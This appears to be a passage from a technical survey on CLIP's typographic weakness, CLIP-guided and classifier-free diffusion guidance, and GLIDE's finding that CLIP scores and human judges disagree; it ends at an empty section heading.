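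Materzyńska and colleagues measured how closely CLIP's image network connects a written word with the thing it names. They replaced each class name with a picture of the name in plain letters, then used only the image network to match photographs with these word pictures. The match was correct for 15.6 percent of photographs in a set with 365 kinds of places and 10.6 percent in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Chance would give about 0.3 and 0.1 percent. Ordinary CLIP, which compares photographs with texts, scored 37.3 and 56.7 percent without specially written prompts. So a word and the thing it names have something in common in CLIP's image space, but they are far from interchangeable.

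CLIP can also match spellings it has almost certainly never seen. Given a picture of a random string of letters, it picked the right string out of 20,000 in 62 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for real words. Writing a prompt into a picture can therefore raise the picture's score even if the prompt doesn't name a familiar object.

This effect seems to be limited outside the Latin alphabet. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP recognized scripts such as Japanese and Arabic, but they found no case in which it connected words in those scripts with their meanings. That fits one of CLIPDraw's odder results, in which the Japanese word for "bicycle" produced something like a screenshot of Google Maps with a Japanese-looking character in the corner.

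### The apple is still in CLIP's vector

A written label can change how CLIP classifies a picture without erasing the object from the picture's CLIP vector. DALL-E 2's decoder is a diffusion model that turns a CLIP image vector back into a picture. When Ramesh and colleagues gave it the vector for the apple labeled "iPod", it still usually drew apples and never drew an iPod.

The vector must therefore contain enough information about the apple for the decoder to use, even though its cosine with "iPod" is higher. Ramesh and colleagues show only a few attacked photographs, and because the decoder was trained on real pictures, it may reconstruct an apple with a note more easily than an iPod that looks like an apple. But the result suggests that CLIP represents the written word and the visible object somewhat separately, so it may be possible to ignore one and keep the other.

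### Taking the spelling out of CLIP

Materzyńska and colleagues tried to do this with a matrix $W$ that keeps some directions in CLIP's 512-dimensional space and discards others. Their altered score for an image vector $x$ and text vector $y$ is

$$\cos(Wx,Wy)$$

They trained one matrix to ignore spelling and another to focus on it, leaving CLIP's networks unchanged. The training examples were ImageNet photographs, copies of them with a word printed on top, and pictures of words alone. Half the examples used random letters instead of real words. The "forget to spell" matrix learned to bring a photograph close to the copy with printed text and to move pictures of words away from the matching text. The "learn to spell" matrix was trained to do the opposite.

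Both used the penalty $\|I-WW^T\|$, which keeps $W$ close to an orthogonal projection. Such a projection can drop directions but can't stretch the ones that remain, so it preserves much of what CLIP has learned. Without the penalty, training could distort the whole space, and pictures made with "forget to spell" all turned into the same red background.

The chosen "forget to spell" matrix kept 256 dimensions. It reduced CLIP's accuracy at matching pictures of real words with their text from 76.3 to 1.4 percent. On ImageNet photographs with words printed over them, accuracy rose from 33.0 to 40.6 percent. On clean photographs it fell from 56.7 to 50.4 percent, because the matrix also removed some information that was useful for recognizing objects.

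The improvement was larger on a separate set of 180 photographs of real objects with misleading labels. CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4 percent of them, and the altered version in 77.2 percent. This is encouraging because the matrix was trained only on words added by computer, though the set covers just 20 objects and 8 labels.

Materzyńska and colleagues then used the altered scores to guide VQGAN, as VQGAN+CLIP does with the ordinary score. With each of the three versions, they made 1,000 pictures from real words and 1,000 from random strings. For prompts such as "peas" and "police", the pictures made with ordinary CLIP showed both the thing named and letters from its name. "Forget to spell" produced the thing without the letters, while "learn to spell" produced imperfect but legible writing.

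To measure the difference, they ran a text-recognition program on the pictures. They counted a detection if the word took up more than 10 percent of the image and shared at least two letters with the prompt. The detection rate was 25.43 points higher with "learn to spell" than with ordinary CLIP, and 54.92 points higher than with "forget to spell". Assuming these gaps are percentage points, ordinary CLIP's rate was 29.49 points above that of "forget to spell", so at least 29 percent of its pictures had detectable letters.

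That is the best estimate here of how often such lettering appears, but it probably overstates the problem for ordinary prompts. Every prompt was a single word or string, and half were meaningless, which left the program little to draw except letters. Many of the real words were abstract, such as "economics" and "equal". Requiring only two shared letters is also a generous standard. The size requirement, however, would lower the estimate by excluding a small word in a corner, like CLIPDraw's "Yeti".

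The comparison between the versions is stronger evidence than the rate itself because all three used the same generator. The large differences must therefore come from the score that guided it. Even with "forget to spell", some pictures kept letters from the prompt, and others had a texture resembling writing, though it looked more like an Asian script than the Latin alphabet.

### Typographic attacks in 2025 and 2026

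Later research treats the weakness as unsolved. *Web Artifact Attacks* applies the concern to both CLIP and newer systems such as LLaVA, which can answer questions about pictures. It criticizes earlier attacks for using only text that matches the target class and sets out to study a wider range of misleading details. Most well-known examples do use the target's name, though Goh and colleagues' "meow" and dollar signs are partial exceptions.

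*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (July 2026) still described irrelevant text as a "critical yet underexplored failure mode" of CLIP. It also notes that CLIP-trained models provide the image encoders for most modern large vision-language models. Replacing a CLIP score with such a model's judgment may therefore not remove the problem, because the model's encoder may have the same weakness. Each scorer needs testing, since the language model that receives the encoder's output may be able to tell a label from the object it is stuck to.

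### When the words belong in the picture

Some prompts call for written words. A stop sign needs the word "STOP", and a neon sign reading "backprop" needs that word. The joke in the *Vogue* cover from Paint.wtf depended on its lettering, and CLIPDraw's mixture of English and Japanese-looking characters is a reasonable response to the prompt "Translation". Scoring such pictures with "forget to spell" would discard evidence that they match their prompts.

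A useful test is whether an ordinary picture of the scene would include the words. A poster has a title, but a yeti taking a selfie doesn't normally have its name floating beside it. What remains without the writing also matters. If the yeti is still recognizable, the letters are an unwanted addition to a picture that otherwise fits the prompt, while a Paint.wtf entry that consists only of the prompt would be blank.

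The CLIP score does not reflect either distinction. A person can check both by looking at the picture. A program could approximate the second check by finding the text, painting over it and scoring the picture again. A large drop in the score would be a reason to look more closely, although it would be expected for a picture of a stop sign.

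## CLIP-guided diffusion: using CLIP's gradient during denoising

VQGAN+CLIP and CLIPDraw had no model of what whole pictures usually look like, so CLIP's gradient had to arrange the scene as well as match it to the prompt. A diffusion model has learned this from photographs, so each denoising step makes the picture more realistic while CLIP's gradient moves it towards the prompt. In 2021 Katherine Crowson published notebooks (programs that run in a web browser) that combined the two. Neither model needed further training, and EleutherAI's *CLIP-Guided Diffusion* describes the technique as a cheap way to make images from text. But OpenAI had trained CLIP on clean images, and the picture is noisy during most of the denoising process.

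### Classifier guidance

CLIP guidance adapts a method that Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used to make pictures of a chosen ImageNet class. They trained a classifier on pictures with noise added, covering every noise level that occurs during denoising. At each step, they then moved the diffusion model's prediction in the direction that made the wanted class $y$ more probable:

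$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu+\lambda\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t),\;\Sigma\big)$$

As in the first section's formula for CLIP guidance, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the predicted mean and variance of the next image, and $\lambda$ is the guidance scale.

With $\lambda=1$ the formula follows from ordinary probability. To produce images of class $y$, each step should weight every possible next image $x$ by the classifier's probability for $y$. The logarithm of the diffusion model's own distribution is a quadratic around $\mu$. If the steps are small, the classifier's log-probability is close to a straight line with slope $g$, and adding the two gives

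$$-\tfrac12(x-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)+g^T(x-\mu)=-\tfrac12(x-\mu-\Sigma g)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu-\Sigma g)+\text{constant}$$

This is a normal distribution with the same variance and its mean shifted by $\Sigma g$. The classifier therefore changes the picture most where the diffusion model's next step has the highest variance.

A guidance scale of $\lambda$ corresponds to raising the classifier's probability to the power $\lambda$. If the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.9 and another 0.5, the first gets 1.8 times the weight of the second at scale 1 and about 357 times at scale 10.

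Dhariwal and Nichol needed a guidance scale larger than 1 for a diffusion model that took no class labels. At scale 1, the classifier gave the finished pictures a probability of around 50 percent for the right class, but the pictures didn't look like that class. At scale 10, the probability rose to nearly 100 percent and the pictures looked right, though they were less varied. FID was 26.2 without guidance, 33.0 at scale 1 and 12.0 at scale 10. Stronger guidance improved the pictures in this case, whereas one would expect it to make them worse if the gradient led mainly to adversarial textures.

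Ho and Salimans (2022) pointed out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that classifier guidance can be interpreted as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the classifier. A good FID doesn't rule this out, because FID also relies on an image classifier.

### Replacing the classifier with CLIP

An ImageNet classifier covers 1,000 classes, while CLIP can score an image against any text. For CLIP guidance, Nichol and colleagues keep the same shift but replace the log-probability with $f(x_t)\cdot g(c)$, the dot product of CLIP's image and text vectors. If both vectors have length 1, the dot product is the CLIP score. As before, guidance then multiplies an image's weight by $e^{\lambda S}$, where $S$ is its score. Choosing the best of $n$ images can make any image at most $n$ times more likely, but guidance has no fixed limit. The factor $e^{\lambda S}$ only roughly describes what the program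 does. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, cite a proof that guidance at scales other than 1 doesn't generally correspond to a valid probability distribution.

The dot product also lacks a safeguard that classification has. When CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with several texts, only the differences between their cosines matter, so a pattern that raises every cosine by 0.05 doesn't change the classification, though it does raise the dot product by 0.05. Freiberger and colleagues showed that such patterns exist with an unrecognizable picture that matched ten painting titles at once.

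### Scoring a picture that is still mostly noise

During denoising, the current image is a mixture of a clean picture $x_0$ and random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

During denoising, $\bar\alpha_t$ rises from near 0, when the image is almost pure noise, to near 1. At 0.01, the picture has a tenth of its normal contrast and the noise is almost at full strength. CLIP wasn't trained on images degraded in this way, so there is little reason to trust its score for them and even less to trust the score's gradient.

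One way around this is to give CLIP an estimate of the finished picture. Avrahami, Lischinski and Fried (2021), in *Blended Diffusion for Text-driven Editing of Natural Images*, set out the calculation. The diffusion model already predicts the noise in the image, and subtracting that prediction $\hat\epsilon$ gives

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

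The estimate of the clean image is poor early in denoising. Any error in $\hat\epsilon$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$, which is about 10 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01 and falls to 1 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5. Nichol and colleagues suggest that the blurriness of intermediate images is also a problem, since CLIP didn't learn to recognize blurry images either. According to Avrahami and colleagues, Crowson's notebook used CLIP to score a weighted mix of the estimate and the noisy image.

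### What Crowson's notebooks added

nerdyrodent's *CLIP-Guided-Diffusion*, a version for home computers, lists the generators Crowson used. The 256-pixel notebook ran an OpenAI diffusion model trained on ImageNet without class labels, and the 512-pixel notebook ran an adapted version of a class-conditional one. Neither took text, so the prompt could affect the picture only through CLIP.

The programmer afiaka87 turned the notebook into a command-line program and documented its losses in *CLIP Guided Diffusion*. The weights below are the program's defaults, and Crowson's may have differed.

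| Loss | What it discourages | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical distance | A wide angle between CLIP's image and text vectors | 1,000 |
| Smoothness | Differences between neighboring pixels | 150 |
| Range | Color values beyond what a screen can show | 50 |
| Saturation | Overly strong colors | 0 |
| Perceptual | Departures from a starting image, as measured by the recognition network VGG | 0 |

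The saturation loss came from another developer, nshepperd. The perceptual loss applies only when the user supplies a starting image. The program scores 16 random crops at each step, or 16,000 per image over the default 1,000 steps.

The smoothness loss is the term that most directly penalizes adversarial textures. In its usual form, it adds up the squared differences between neighboring pixels. A checkerboard that raises and lowers alternate pixels by one brightness level makes every pair of neighbors differ by two levels. A smooth fade from black to white across 256 pixels makes horizontal neighbors differ by one level and vertical neighbors not at all. The nearly invisible checkerboard therefore adds eight times as much to the loss as the fade. Sharp outlines add far more than either, so a high weight on this loss would soften the whole picture along with the texture.

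Users had to balance these terms. The page for afiaka87's *CLIP Guided Diffusion* on the hosting site Replicate warns that generation can be "somewhat unstable" and that some captions need different weights for the CLIP, smoothness and range losses. The documentation recommends a CLIP weight of 1,000 to 2,000 for most image sizes, but suggests starting at about 5 for the 64-pixel model, "for unclear reasons". A later program listed by Ecosyste.ms scales the CLIP weight with the number of pixels, so the weight triples when a picture grows from 512 × 512 to 1024 × 768.

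The command-line program can also skip CLIP for the first fifth of the steps, on the grounds that guidance doesn't help when the image is pure noise. This saves time, but CLIP then can't influence the stage at which the broad layout begins to form.

### A CLIP model trained on noisy images

Nichol and colleagues handled the noise by training new CLIP models on noisy images. The image network received the noisy picture and the step number, and the training objective stayed the same. Such a model can score $x_t$ directly, so the program doesn't have to estimate the finished picture.

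GLIDE compares this approach with Crowson's notebook in Appendix D. A ViT-B model trained on noisy 64 × 64 versions of CLIP's original training images guided an ImageNet diffusion model at a fixed scale of 15.0. The diffusion model expected a class label, so it was given a new random one at every step. A separate diffusion model then enlarged the result to 256 × 256 pixels. GLIDE reports that the pictures, made without augmentation or auxiliary losses, were as good as the notebook's or better. This judgment was made by eye, and the paper reports no score or ratings.

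The two systems also differed in more than their CLIP models. The notebook guided a 256-pixel model, so CLIP's gradient could change 196,608 color values. The noised CLIP model's gradient could change only 12,288, which left fewer values across which small changes could add up. The enlarging model then drew the fine detail without CLIP guidance and may have covered some of the texture that remained. The result is good evidence that a noise-aware CLIP can produce decent pictures without the notebook's additions, but weaker evidence that noise was the notebook's main problem.

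Training CLIP on images with random noise also doesn't make it robust to patterns optimized by gradient to raise its score. In GLIDE's main experiments, which used a larger noised CLIP model, people still preferred images made with classifier-free guidance to those made with CLIP guidance.

Another of their trials shows that CLIP's gradient can pull a diffusion model far from its usual output. Nichol and colleagues had trained a small version of GLIDE on data from which they had removed pictures of people, and in their tests it produced no recognizable humans on its own. When they put it into Crowson's program with the public CLIP model, the two models together produced some face-like shapes and recognizable expressions. Crowson's original combination often gave more recognizable results, so the small GLIDE model did limit CLIP's effect.

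### Blended Diffusion and adversarial edits

Avrahami and colleagues used CLIP guidance to edit part of a real photograph. The user marks a region and describes what should appear there. At each step, the program uses CLIP to guide the marked region, then replaces everything outside it with the original photograph at the same noise level. The next denoising step smooths the boundary between the two.

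They report that the search "frequently" improved the CLIP score without making the requested change. The diffusion model's tendency to produce realistic pictures evidently did not prevent this, perhaps because a photograph with a faint pattern still looks realistic.

Avrahami and colleagues used a remedy close to FuseDream's. They averaged the CLIP gradients from several copies of the estimated clean image, each with a different change of perspective. From the same random start, the edits for "sausages" and "huge avocado" looked more natural and fitted their surroundings better with this augmentation than without it. Avrahami and colleagues judged these examples by eye and did not measure how often the failure occurred with and without augmentation.

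They did ask people to rate edits from four methods on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Method | Realism | Background kept | Match to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended Diffusion | 3.93 | 4.73 | 4.63 |
| CLIP-guided diffusion with a background loss | 3.50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| Paint by Word, an earlier GAN method | 3.31 | 3.25 | 3.14 |
| VQGAN+CLIP adapted to local edits | 1.94 | 3.37 | 3.01 |

These ratings mostly show the benefit of blending in the original image. They don't test the augmentation, because the second method used it too. The study was also small, with six edits per method, all on GAN-generated images chosen from the Paint by Word paper.

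Augmentation did not prevent written words here either. For "rubber toy", one edit was a sign with the word "rubber" on it. Another showed only part of a toy but still ranked well by CLIP score, because the ranking used only the edited region.

Avrahami and colleagues called retraining CLIP on noisy images impractical but named it as a direction for research. Nichol and colleagues were already retraining CLIP this way, using OpenAI's computing resources.

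### Guiding with an adversarially trained classifier

Kawar and colleagues tested whether a classifier's adversarial weaknesses make its guidance worse. To train an ImageNet classifier, they added random noise to pictures, as Dhariwal and Nichol had done, then searched for a small change to each noisy picture that would make the classifier give the wrong answer. The search stopped as soon as it succeeded, or after seven gradient steps. They then trained the classifier to predict the correct class for the altered picture.

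Training an ordinary classifier does not constrain its gradients in a comparable way. Kawar and colleagues cite a proof that a network's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy or training loss. When they used gradients to change photographs towards a new class, the adversarially trained classifier produced clearer features of that class and less noise than the ordinary one.

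They then guided the same diffusion model with each classifier at that classifier's best scale. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

| Guidance | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

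The gain in FID is small, and a metric that relies on a classifier is poorly suited to resolving doubts about classifiers. Kawar and colleagues therefore showed people 200 pairs of pictures, each made from the same class and the same random start, and asked which picture was more realistic and better aligned with the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4 percent favored the picture from the adversarially trained classifier, 32.4 percent favored the one from the ordinary classifier, and about 27 percent were "same". The picture from the adversarially trained classifier got more votes than the other in 61.5 percent of pairs, and fewer in 31.5 percent.

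Better gradients produced pictures that people preferred, though not by a wide margin. The ordinary classifier had already been trained on random noise, which earlier research had found makes gradients somewhat more meaningful. The survey question also combined realism with the match to the class, so it's impossible to tell from the answers which of the two improved. People comparing single pictures also can't notice the loss of variety indicated by the lower recall.

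Kawar and colleagues used class labels instead of free text in the experiment and left CLIP to future work. The following year, Ganz and Elad applied adversarial training to CLIP in CLIPAG, which they tested mainly by changing drawings and pixels directly.

### Classifier-free guidance takes over

Public tools moved to diffusion models that take the prompt as an input and strengthen its effect with classifier-free guidance. This method uses no separate scoring model whose errors could be exploited, and it needs no crops or smoothness loss. However, it requires a diffusion model trained on captions, and Crowson's ImageNet generators were not. The change therefore depended as much on new generators becoming available as on CLIP's faults.

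The best-known of these was Stable Diffusion, released in 2022. Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook adapted from Hugging Face's code, sets the classifier-free guidance scale to 7.5 and generates a picture in 30 steps. Developers of the older programs also turned to classifier-free guidance. Crowson released a text-to-image model that uses it, *clip-guided-diffusion-cfg*, and afiaka87 now directs users to versions of GLIDE, describing them as "much faster and more reliable".

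CLIP guidance remained available as an optional add-on. Hugging Face's *CLIP Guided Stable diffusion* notebook adds it to Stable Diffusion, using newer CLIP models from the research group LAION. It is also still taught, for example in Ontario Tech University's *Conditional Image Generation with Diffusion Models* (2026), which covers it between classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance. Media Synthesis Museum's *CLIP-Guided Diffusion*, an online demo of the 2021 method, is presented as an attempt to preserve the technique.

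## GLIDE: CLIP score and human judges disagree

In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (first published as a workshop paper in 2021), Ho and Salimans compared classifier guidance to an adversarial attack and asked whether it improves FID and Inception Score only by fooling classifiers. To find out, they developed a form of guidance that uses no classifier.

In December 2021, Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance on GLIDE. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more, but people found the images from classifier-free guidance more realistic and a better match for their captions.

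### Guidance without a classifier

The guiding classifier and the Inception network that computes the metrics are different models, but both learned to recognize ImageNet classes, so a pattern that fools one may also fool the other. Ho and Salimans also suspected that classifier guidance might improve these metrics because following a classifier's gradient somewhat resembles GAN training, and GANs already did well on them.

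Their alternative needs a diffusion model that can predict the noise in an image both with and without the class label or caption. One network can learn to do both if the training program leaves out the label at random. Leaving it out 10 or 20 percent of the time worked about equally well, and 50 percent worked worse. To generate an image, the program runs the network twice at each step and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

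$$\hat\epsilon(x_t\mid c)=\epsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the caption or label, $\varnothing$ is an empty one, and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=1$ the empty-caption terms cancel, which leaves the model's ordinary prediction for the caption. At $s=3$ the guided prediction is three times as far from the empty-caption prediction as the ordinary one is.

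The idea comes from Bayes' rule, by which a generator that knows how likely an image is with and without a caption can also act as a classifier:

$$p(c\mid x)\propto\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}$$

If the predictions were exact, the formula would correspond to guidance by this implicit classifier, with the ratio raised to the power $s-1$. An image three times as likely with the caption as without it would then get nine times its usual weight at $s=3$. This guidance doesn't favor a faint pattern that raises CLIP's score unless the diffusion model has also learned to associate the pattern with the caption.

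Ho and Salimans tested the method on ImageNet. These are the results for 128 × 128 pixel images and 256 denoising steps:

| Guidance scale $s$ | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no guidance) | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 2.0 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 5.0 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

The best FID was slightly better than the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol reached with classifier guidance. The comparison slightly favors the new method because it runs the diffusion model twice per step. With half as many steps, its best FID was 3.02.

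Guidance can therefore improve both metrics without following a classifier's gradient. Ho and Salimans add that their step is generally not the gradient of any classifier, because the difference between two neural network predictions need not be the gradient of any function. That argument is rather formal, since a very well-trained model's step would be close to the implicit classifier's gradient. A more practical reason for confidence is that the guidance signal comes from a model that learned to generate images.

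The result shows that adversarial effects aren't needed to explain the better metrics from classifier guidance, but it doesn't rule them out. Kawar and colleagues later provided more direct evidence by guiding with a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. FID still improved, which would be surprising if the improvement had come mainly from the ordinary classifier's weaknesses.

### GLIDE's metrics

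GLIDE's main diffusion model had 3.5 billion parameters and produced 64 × 64 pixel images, which a second model enlarged to 256 × 256. Nichol and colleagues first trained it on captioned images, then trained it further with 20 percent of the captions left empty so that it could use classifier-free guidance.

The model received the caption regardless of the kind of guidance, and "unguided" here means sampling with the caption but without anything to strengthen its effect. CLIP therefore had to supply less information about the prompt than in Crowson's notebooks, where it was the only source.

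GLIDE uses a noised CLIP model for CLIP guidance, with a final guidance scale of 2.0. This scale is probably applied on top of CLIP's logit scale, which is about 100. If it multiplied the cosine similarity alone, an image that scored 0.05 higher would get only 1.1 times the weight, so guidance would have little effect. With the logit scale included, the same difference multiplies the weight by about 22,000.

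Nichol and colleagues generated images for 30,000 MS-COCO captions, varied the guidance scale for each method and plotted the metrics against each other. They made three comparisons:

| Metrics compared | Result |
|---|---|
| FID and Inception Score | Classifier-free guidance nearly optimal |
| Precision and recall | Classifier-free guidance nearly optimal |
| CLIP score and FID | CLIP guidance ahead, with much larger gains in CLIP score |

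"Optimal" here means Pareto optimal, so no setting of the other method improved one metric without worsening the other. In the first two comparisons, classifier-free guidance matched or beat almost every result from CLIP guidance. In the third, the reverse was true.

Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance scored higher in the third comparison because it was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model that computed the score, rather than making images that fit their captions better. The other metrics couldn't settle the question because they don't use the caption, so the researchers asked people to judge the images.

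### What people preferred

The evaluators compared pairs of 256 × 256 images under the same voting rules as in the comparison with DALL-E. Nichol and colleagues first had people compare guidance scales within each method and chose 3.0 for classifier-free guidance and 2.0 for CLIP guidance, so the final comparison used settings that people liked for both methods.

They summarized the votes as Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess:

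| Guidance | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

Only the differences between Elo scores matter. If two systems have scores $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, the first should win this share of comparisons:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(\sigma_j-\sigma_i)/400}}$$

This gives the following expected win rates:

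| Comparison | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance against CLIP guidance | 71% | 62% |
| Classifier-free guidance against none | 73% | 78% |
| CLIP guidance against none | 52% | 69% |

People therefore ranked the two methods in the opposite order to the CLIP score. CLIP guidance still improved the match to the caption, with an expected win rate of 69 percent against unguided images. Its gain of 136 Elo points was a little over 60 percent of the gain from classifier-free guidance. On photorealism, its lead over unguided images was too small to distinguish from chance.

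DALL-E's CLIP reranking showed a similar pattern. It improved caption match by roughly 100 to 120 Elo points when converted to the same scale, but had no consistent effect on realism. Guiding generation with CLIP's gradient therefore helped about as much as using CLIP to choose among hundreds of finished images, although the two tests used different generators.

Nichol and colleagues collected 1,000 comparisons for each question but don't say how many were for each of the three pairs of methods. If each pair got a third, the standard error of a win rate would be at most 2.7 points, so a lead of 62 to 38 is unlikely to be due to chance.

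Nichol and colleagues compared the large GLIDE model with and without classifier-free guidance a second time, in a test of large and small versions of GLIDE. The guided version led on caption match by 168 Elo points instead of 217, which lowers its expected win rate from 78 to 72 percent. Elo scores depend partly on which other systems are in the comparison. An error of that size would weaken the 62 percent result but not reverse it.

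### How much the images' looks affected the votes

Classifier-free guidance had a large lead in photorealism, which may have influenced the votes on caption match. In Nichol and colleagues' comparison with DALL-E, blurring the GLIDE images lowered their Elo scores by about 200 points on photorealism and about 60 on caption match, which gives an idea of the size of this effect.

If every loss of realism lowers the caption-match score at that rate, about 0.3 points per point of photorealism, the 156-point lead in photorealism accounts for 44 to 49 points of the 82-point lead in caption match. The remaining lead corresponds to a win rate of about 55 percent. This estimate is rough because blurring also removes details that matter for caption match, and the faults of CLIP-guided images may affect people's judgments differently than blurring does.

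Even so, the estimate suggests that classifier-free guidance may have been only slightly better at showing what the caption described, though it clearly produced better-looking images. This still conflicts with the CLIP score, which was much higher for CLIP guidance.

### How the inflated score carried over

The CLIP model that guided the images was not the one that scored them:

| | Guiding encoder | Scoring encoder |
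|---|---|---|
| Model | ViT-L, trained on noisy images | Public ViT-B/16 |
| Image size | 64 × 64 pixels | 224 × 224 pixels |
| Patch size | 4 × 4 pixels | 16 × 16 pixels |
| Training data | Half CLIP's original data and half DALL-E's, then a broader set of internet images | CLIP's original data |

Using a separate scoring encoder is a sensible precaution, because a pattern that exploits one network may fail on another. Here it wasn't enough to prevent the CLIP score from favoring CLIP guidance. The two models differed in size and in how they divided up an image, but they were trained with the same objective and on many of the same image-text pairs.

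Such transfer is not automatic, since other CLIP models mostly failed to match Ganz and Elad's unaugmented drawings to their prompts. GLIDE's inflated score more likely comes from features that CLIP models in general tend to score too highly, such as the presence of the right objects regardless of their arrangement, and patterns that depend on one model's exact weights probably contribute little.

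The image size also makes very fine texture less likely. A 64 × 64 image has to be enlarged to 3.5 times its width before the scoring encoder can process it, so each pixel becomes a blotch three or four pixels wide. Any pattern that remains is coarse enough for a person to see in principle, though it may not look like anything in particular.

### What the votes leave open

The human votes support Nichol and colleagues' hypothesis but don't prove it. The researchers measured CLIP scores on 64 × 64 images but collected votes on enlarged ones. The enlarging model added detail, which could have hidden faults in the small images or made those faults more noticeable. This could explain the reversal by itself only if the model lowered the quality of CLIP-guided images relative to the others, and there is no evidence that it did.

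The CLIP score curves covered a range of guidance scales, while the final vote used one scale for each method. CLIP guidance may have gained much of its CLIP score advantage at higher scales that people had already rejected. The GLIDE paper doesn't pair votes with CLIP scores for the same images, so it can't show whether people and CLIP disagreed most about the highest-scoring images.

Nobody isolated an adversarial pattern in GLIDE's images either. Liu and colleagues had a specific example, a dog that scored well as a cat, but GLIDE's evidence is an average over many images. People thought CLIP guidance improved the match to the prompt, so most of the guided images can't have been adversarial in the strict sense of showing nothing that fits the prompt. The CLIP score rose partly because the images matched their prompts better and partly because guidance exploited CLIP's errors, so it rose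 by more than the improvement people could see.

A more specific test would have been to score the same images with a retrieval model unrelated to CLIP, as Liu and colleagues did when evaluating FuseDream. If CLIP guidance had lost its lead on that model's scores, that would have suggested a weakness shared by CLIP models. Scoring shifted and recolored copies of the images would have shown whether the advantage depended on exact alignment, and a text detector could have checked the images for words from their captions.

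### The opposite result in the VQGAN-CLIP study

The order was reversed in Crowson and colleagues' ratings of the released GLIDE models, where CLIP guidance scored 3.3 out of 5 and classifier-free guidance scored 2.3.

CLIP guidance had the higher rating on 10 of the 12 prompts and tied on the other two, so the result did not come from a few unusual prompts. The average difference was 0.93 points, with a standard error across prompts of about 0.24. Crowson and colleagues were promoting a rival system, but they had no obvious interest in which form of GLIDE guidance came second.

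The two studies differed in several ways:

| | Nichol and colleagues | Crowson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main generator | 3.5 billion parameters, full data | 300 million parameters, filtered data |
| Prompts | MS-COCO captions of everyday scenes | 12 prompts, mostly for artworks |
| Judgment | Choice between two images | Rating from 1 to 5 |
| Images shown | Random samples | Best of five, chosen by the researchers |

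The generator's smaller size alone doesn't explain the reversal, though it may contribute, since classifier-free guidance can only amplify what the diffusion model has already learned. Nichol and colleagues also trained a 300-million-parameter model on the full data, and classifier-free guidance raised its caption match by 207 Elo points. On MS-COCO captions, the small model with guidance should beat the large one without guidance about 64 percent of the time.

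The filtered data is a more convincing explanation. OpenAI had removed images of people and some violent images and hate symbols, so the released model trained on a smaller collection. It drew even an orange triangle and a recycling symbol less faithfully than the model of the same size trained on the full data. If its training data included few works by an artist, amplifying the difference between its predictions with and without the artist's name would add little of that artist's style.

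CLIP could supply some of that missing knowledge. The released CLIP model was also trained on filtered data, but that data included a filtered version of CLIP's original dataset, which the generator was not trained on. If the letters in Crowson and colleagues' ratings table follow the order of their example pictures, four of the largest gains came from prompts that named a style or medium: a city in synthwave style, a sketch by Leonardo da Vinci, the Tower of Babel by Turner, and pickled eggs in tempera. Another such prompt, for a waterfall in colored pencil, produced a tie.

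Telling judges to put the match ahead of image quality may also have contributed, by reducing the advantage classifier-free guidance gets from better-looking images. Showing the best of five could have helped whichever method gave more varied results.

Both rankings can therefore be right. Classifier-free guidance works better for everyday scenes that a large generator has learned well, while CLIP guidance can help with styles that a small generator hardly knows. Crowson and colleagues didn't have access to the full GLIDE model, so they couldn't run their art prompts on it to test this explanation.

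Their study is evidence against concluding that people always prefer classifier-free guidance. It doesn't contradict the finding about the CLIP score, because it didn't compare its ratings with CLIP scores.

### The costs of classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans found that strong classifier-free guidance made images less varied and produced saturated colors. Nichol and colleagues got GLIDE's best FID at a guidance scale of 1.5, but people preferred images made at 3.0. A lack of variety worsens FID but doesn't affect votes on single images.

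Guidance can also amplify a generator's biases. The released GLIDE model tended to draw church-like buildings for "a religious place", and classifier-free guidance strengthened this tendency.

Ramesh and colleagues asked people about variety when they compared DALL-E 2 with GLIDE in 2022. Evaluators strongly preferred DALL-E 2's diversity even when the two systems were similarly photorealistic. To choose the sampling settings for that study, the researchers trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features to predict people's judgments of photorealism. OpenAI was still using CLIP's features in place of human judges, but this time with training on human votes and only to choose settings.

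Kawar and colleagues point out that classifier guidance still has an advantage, because users can add new classes by changing the classifier, without retraining the diffusion model, or combine the gradients for several classes in one image.

### Raising scores with the guidance scale

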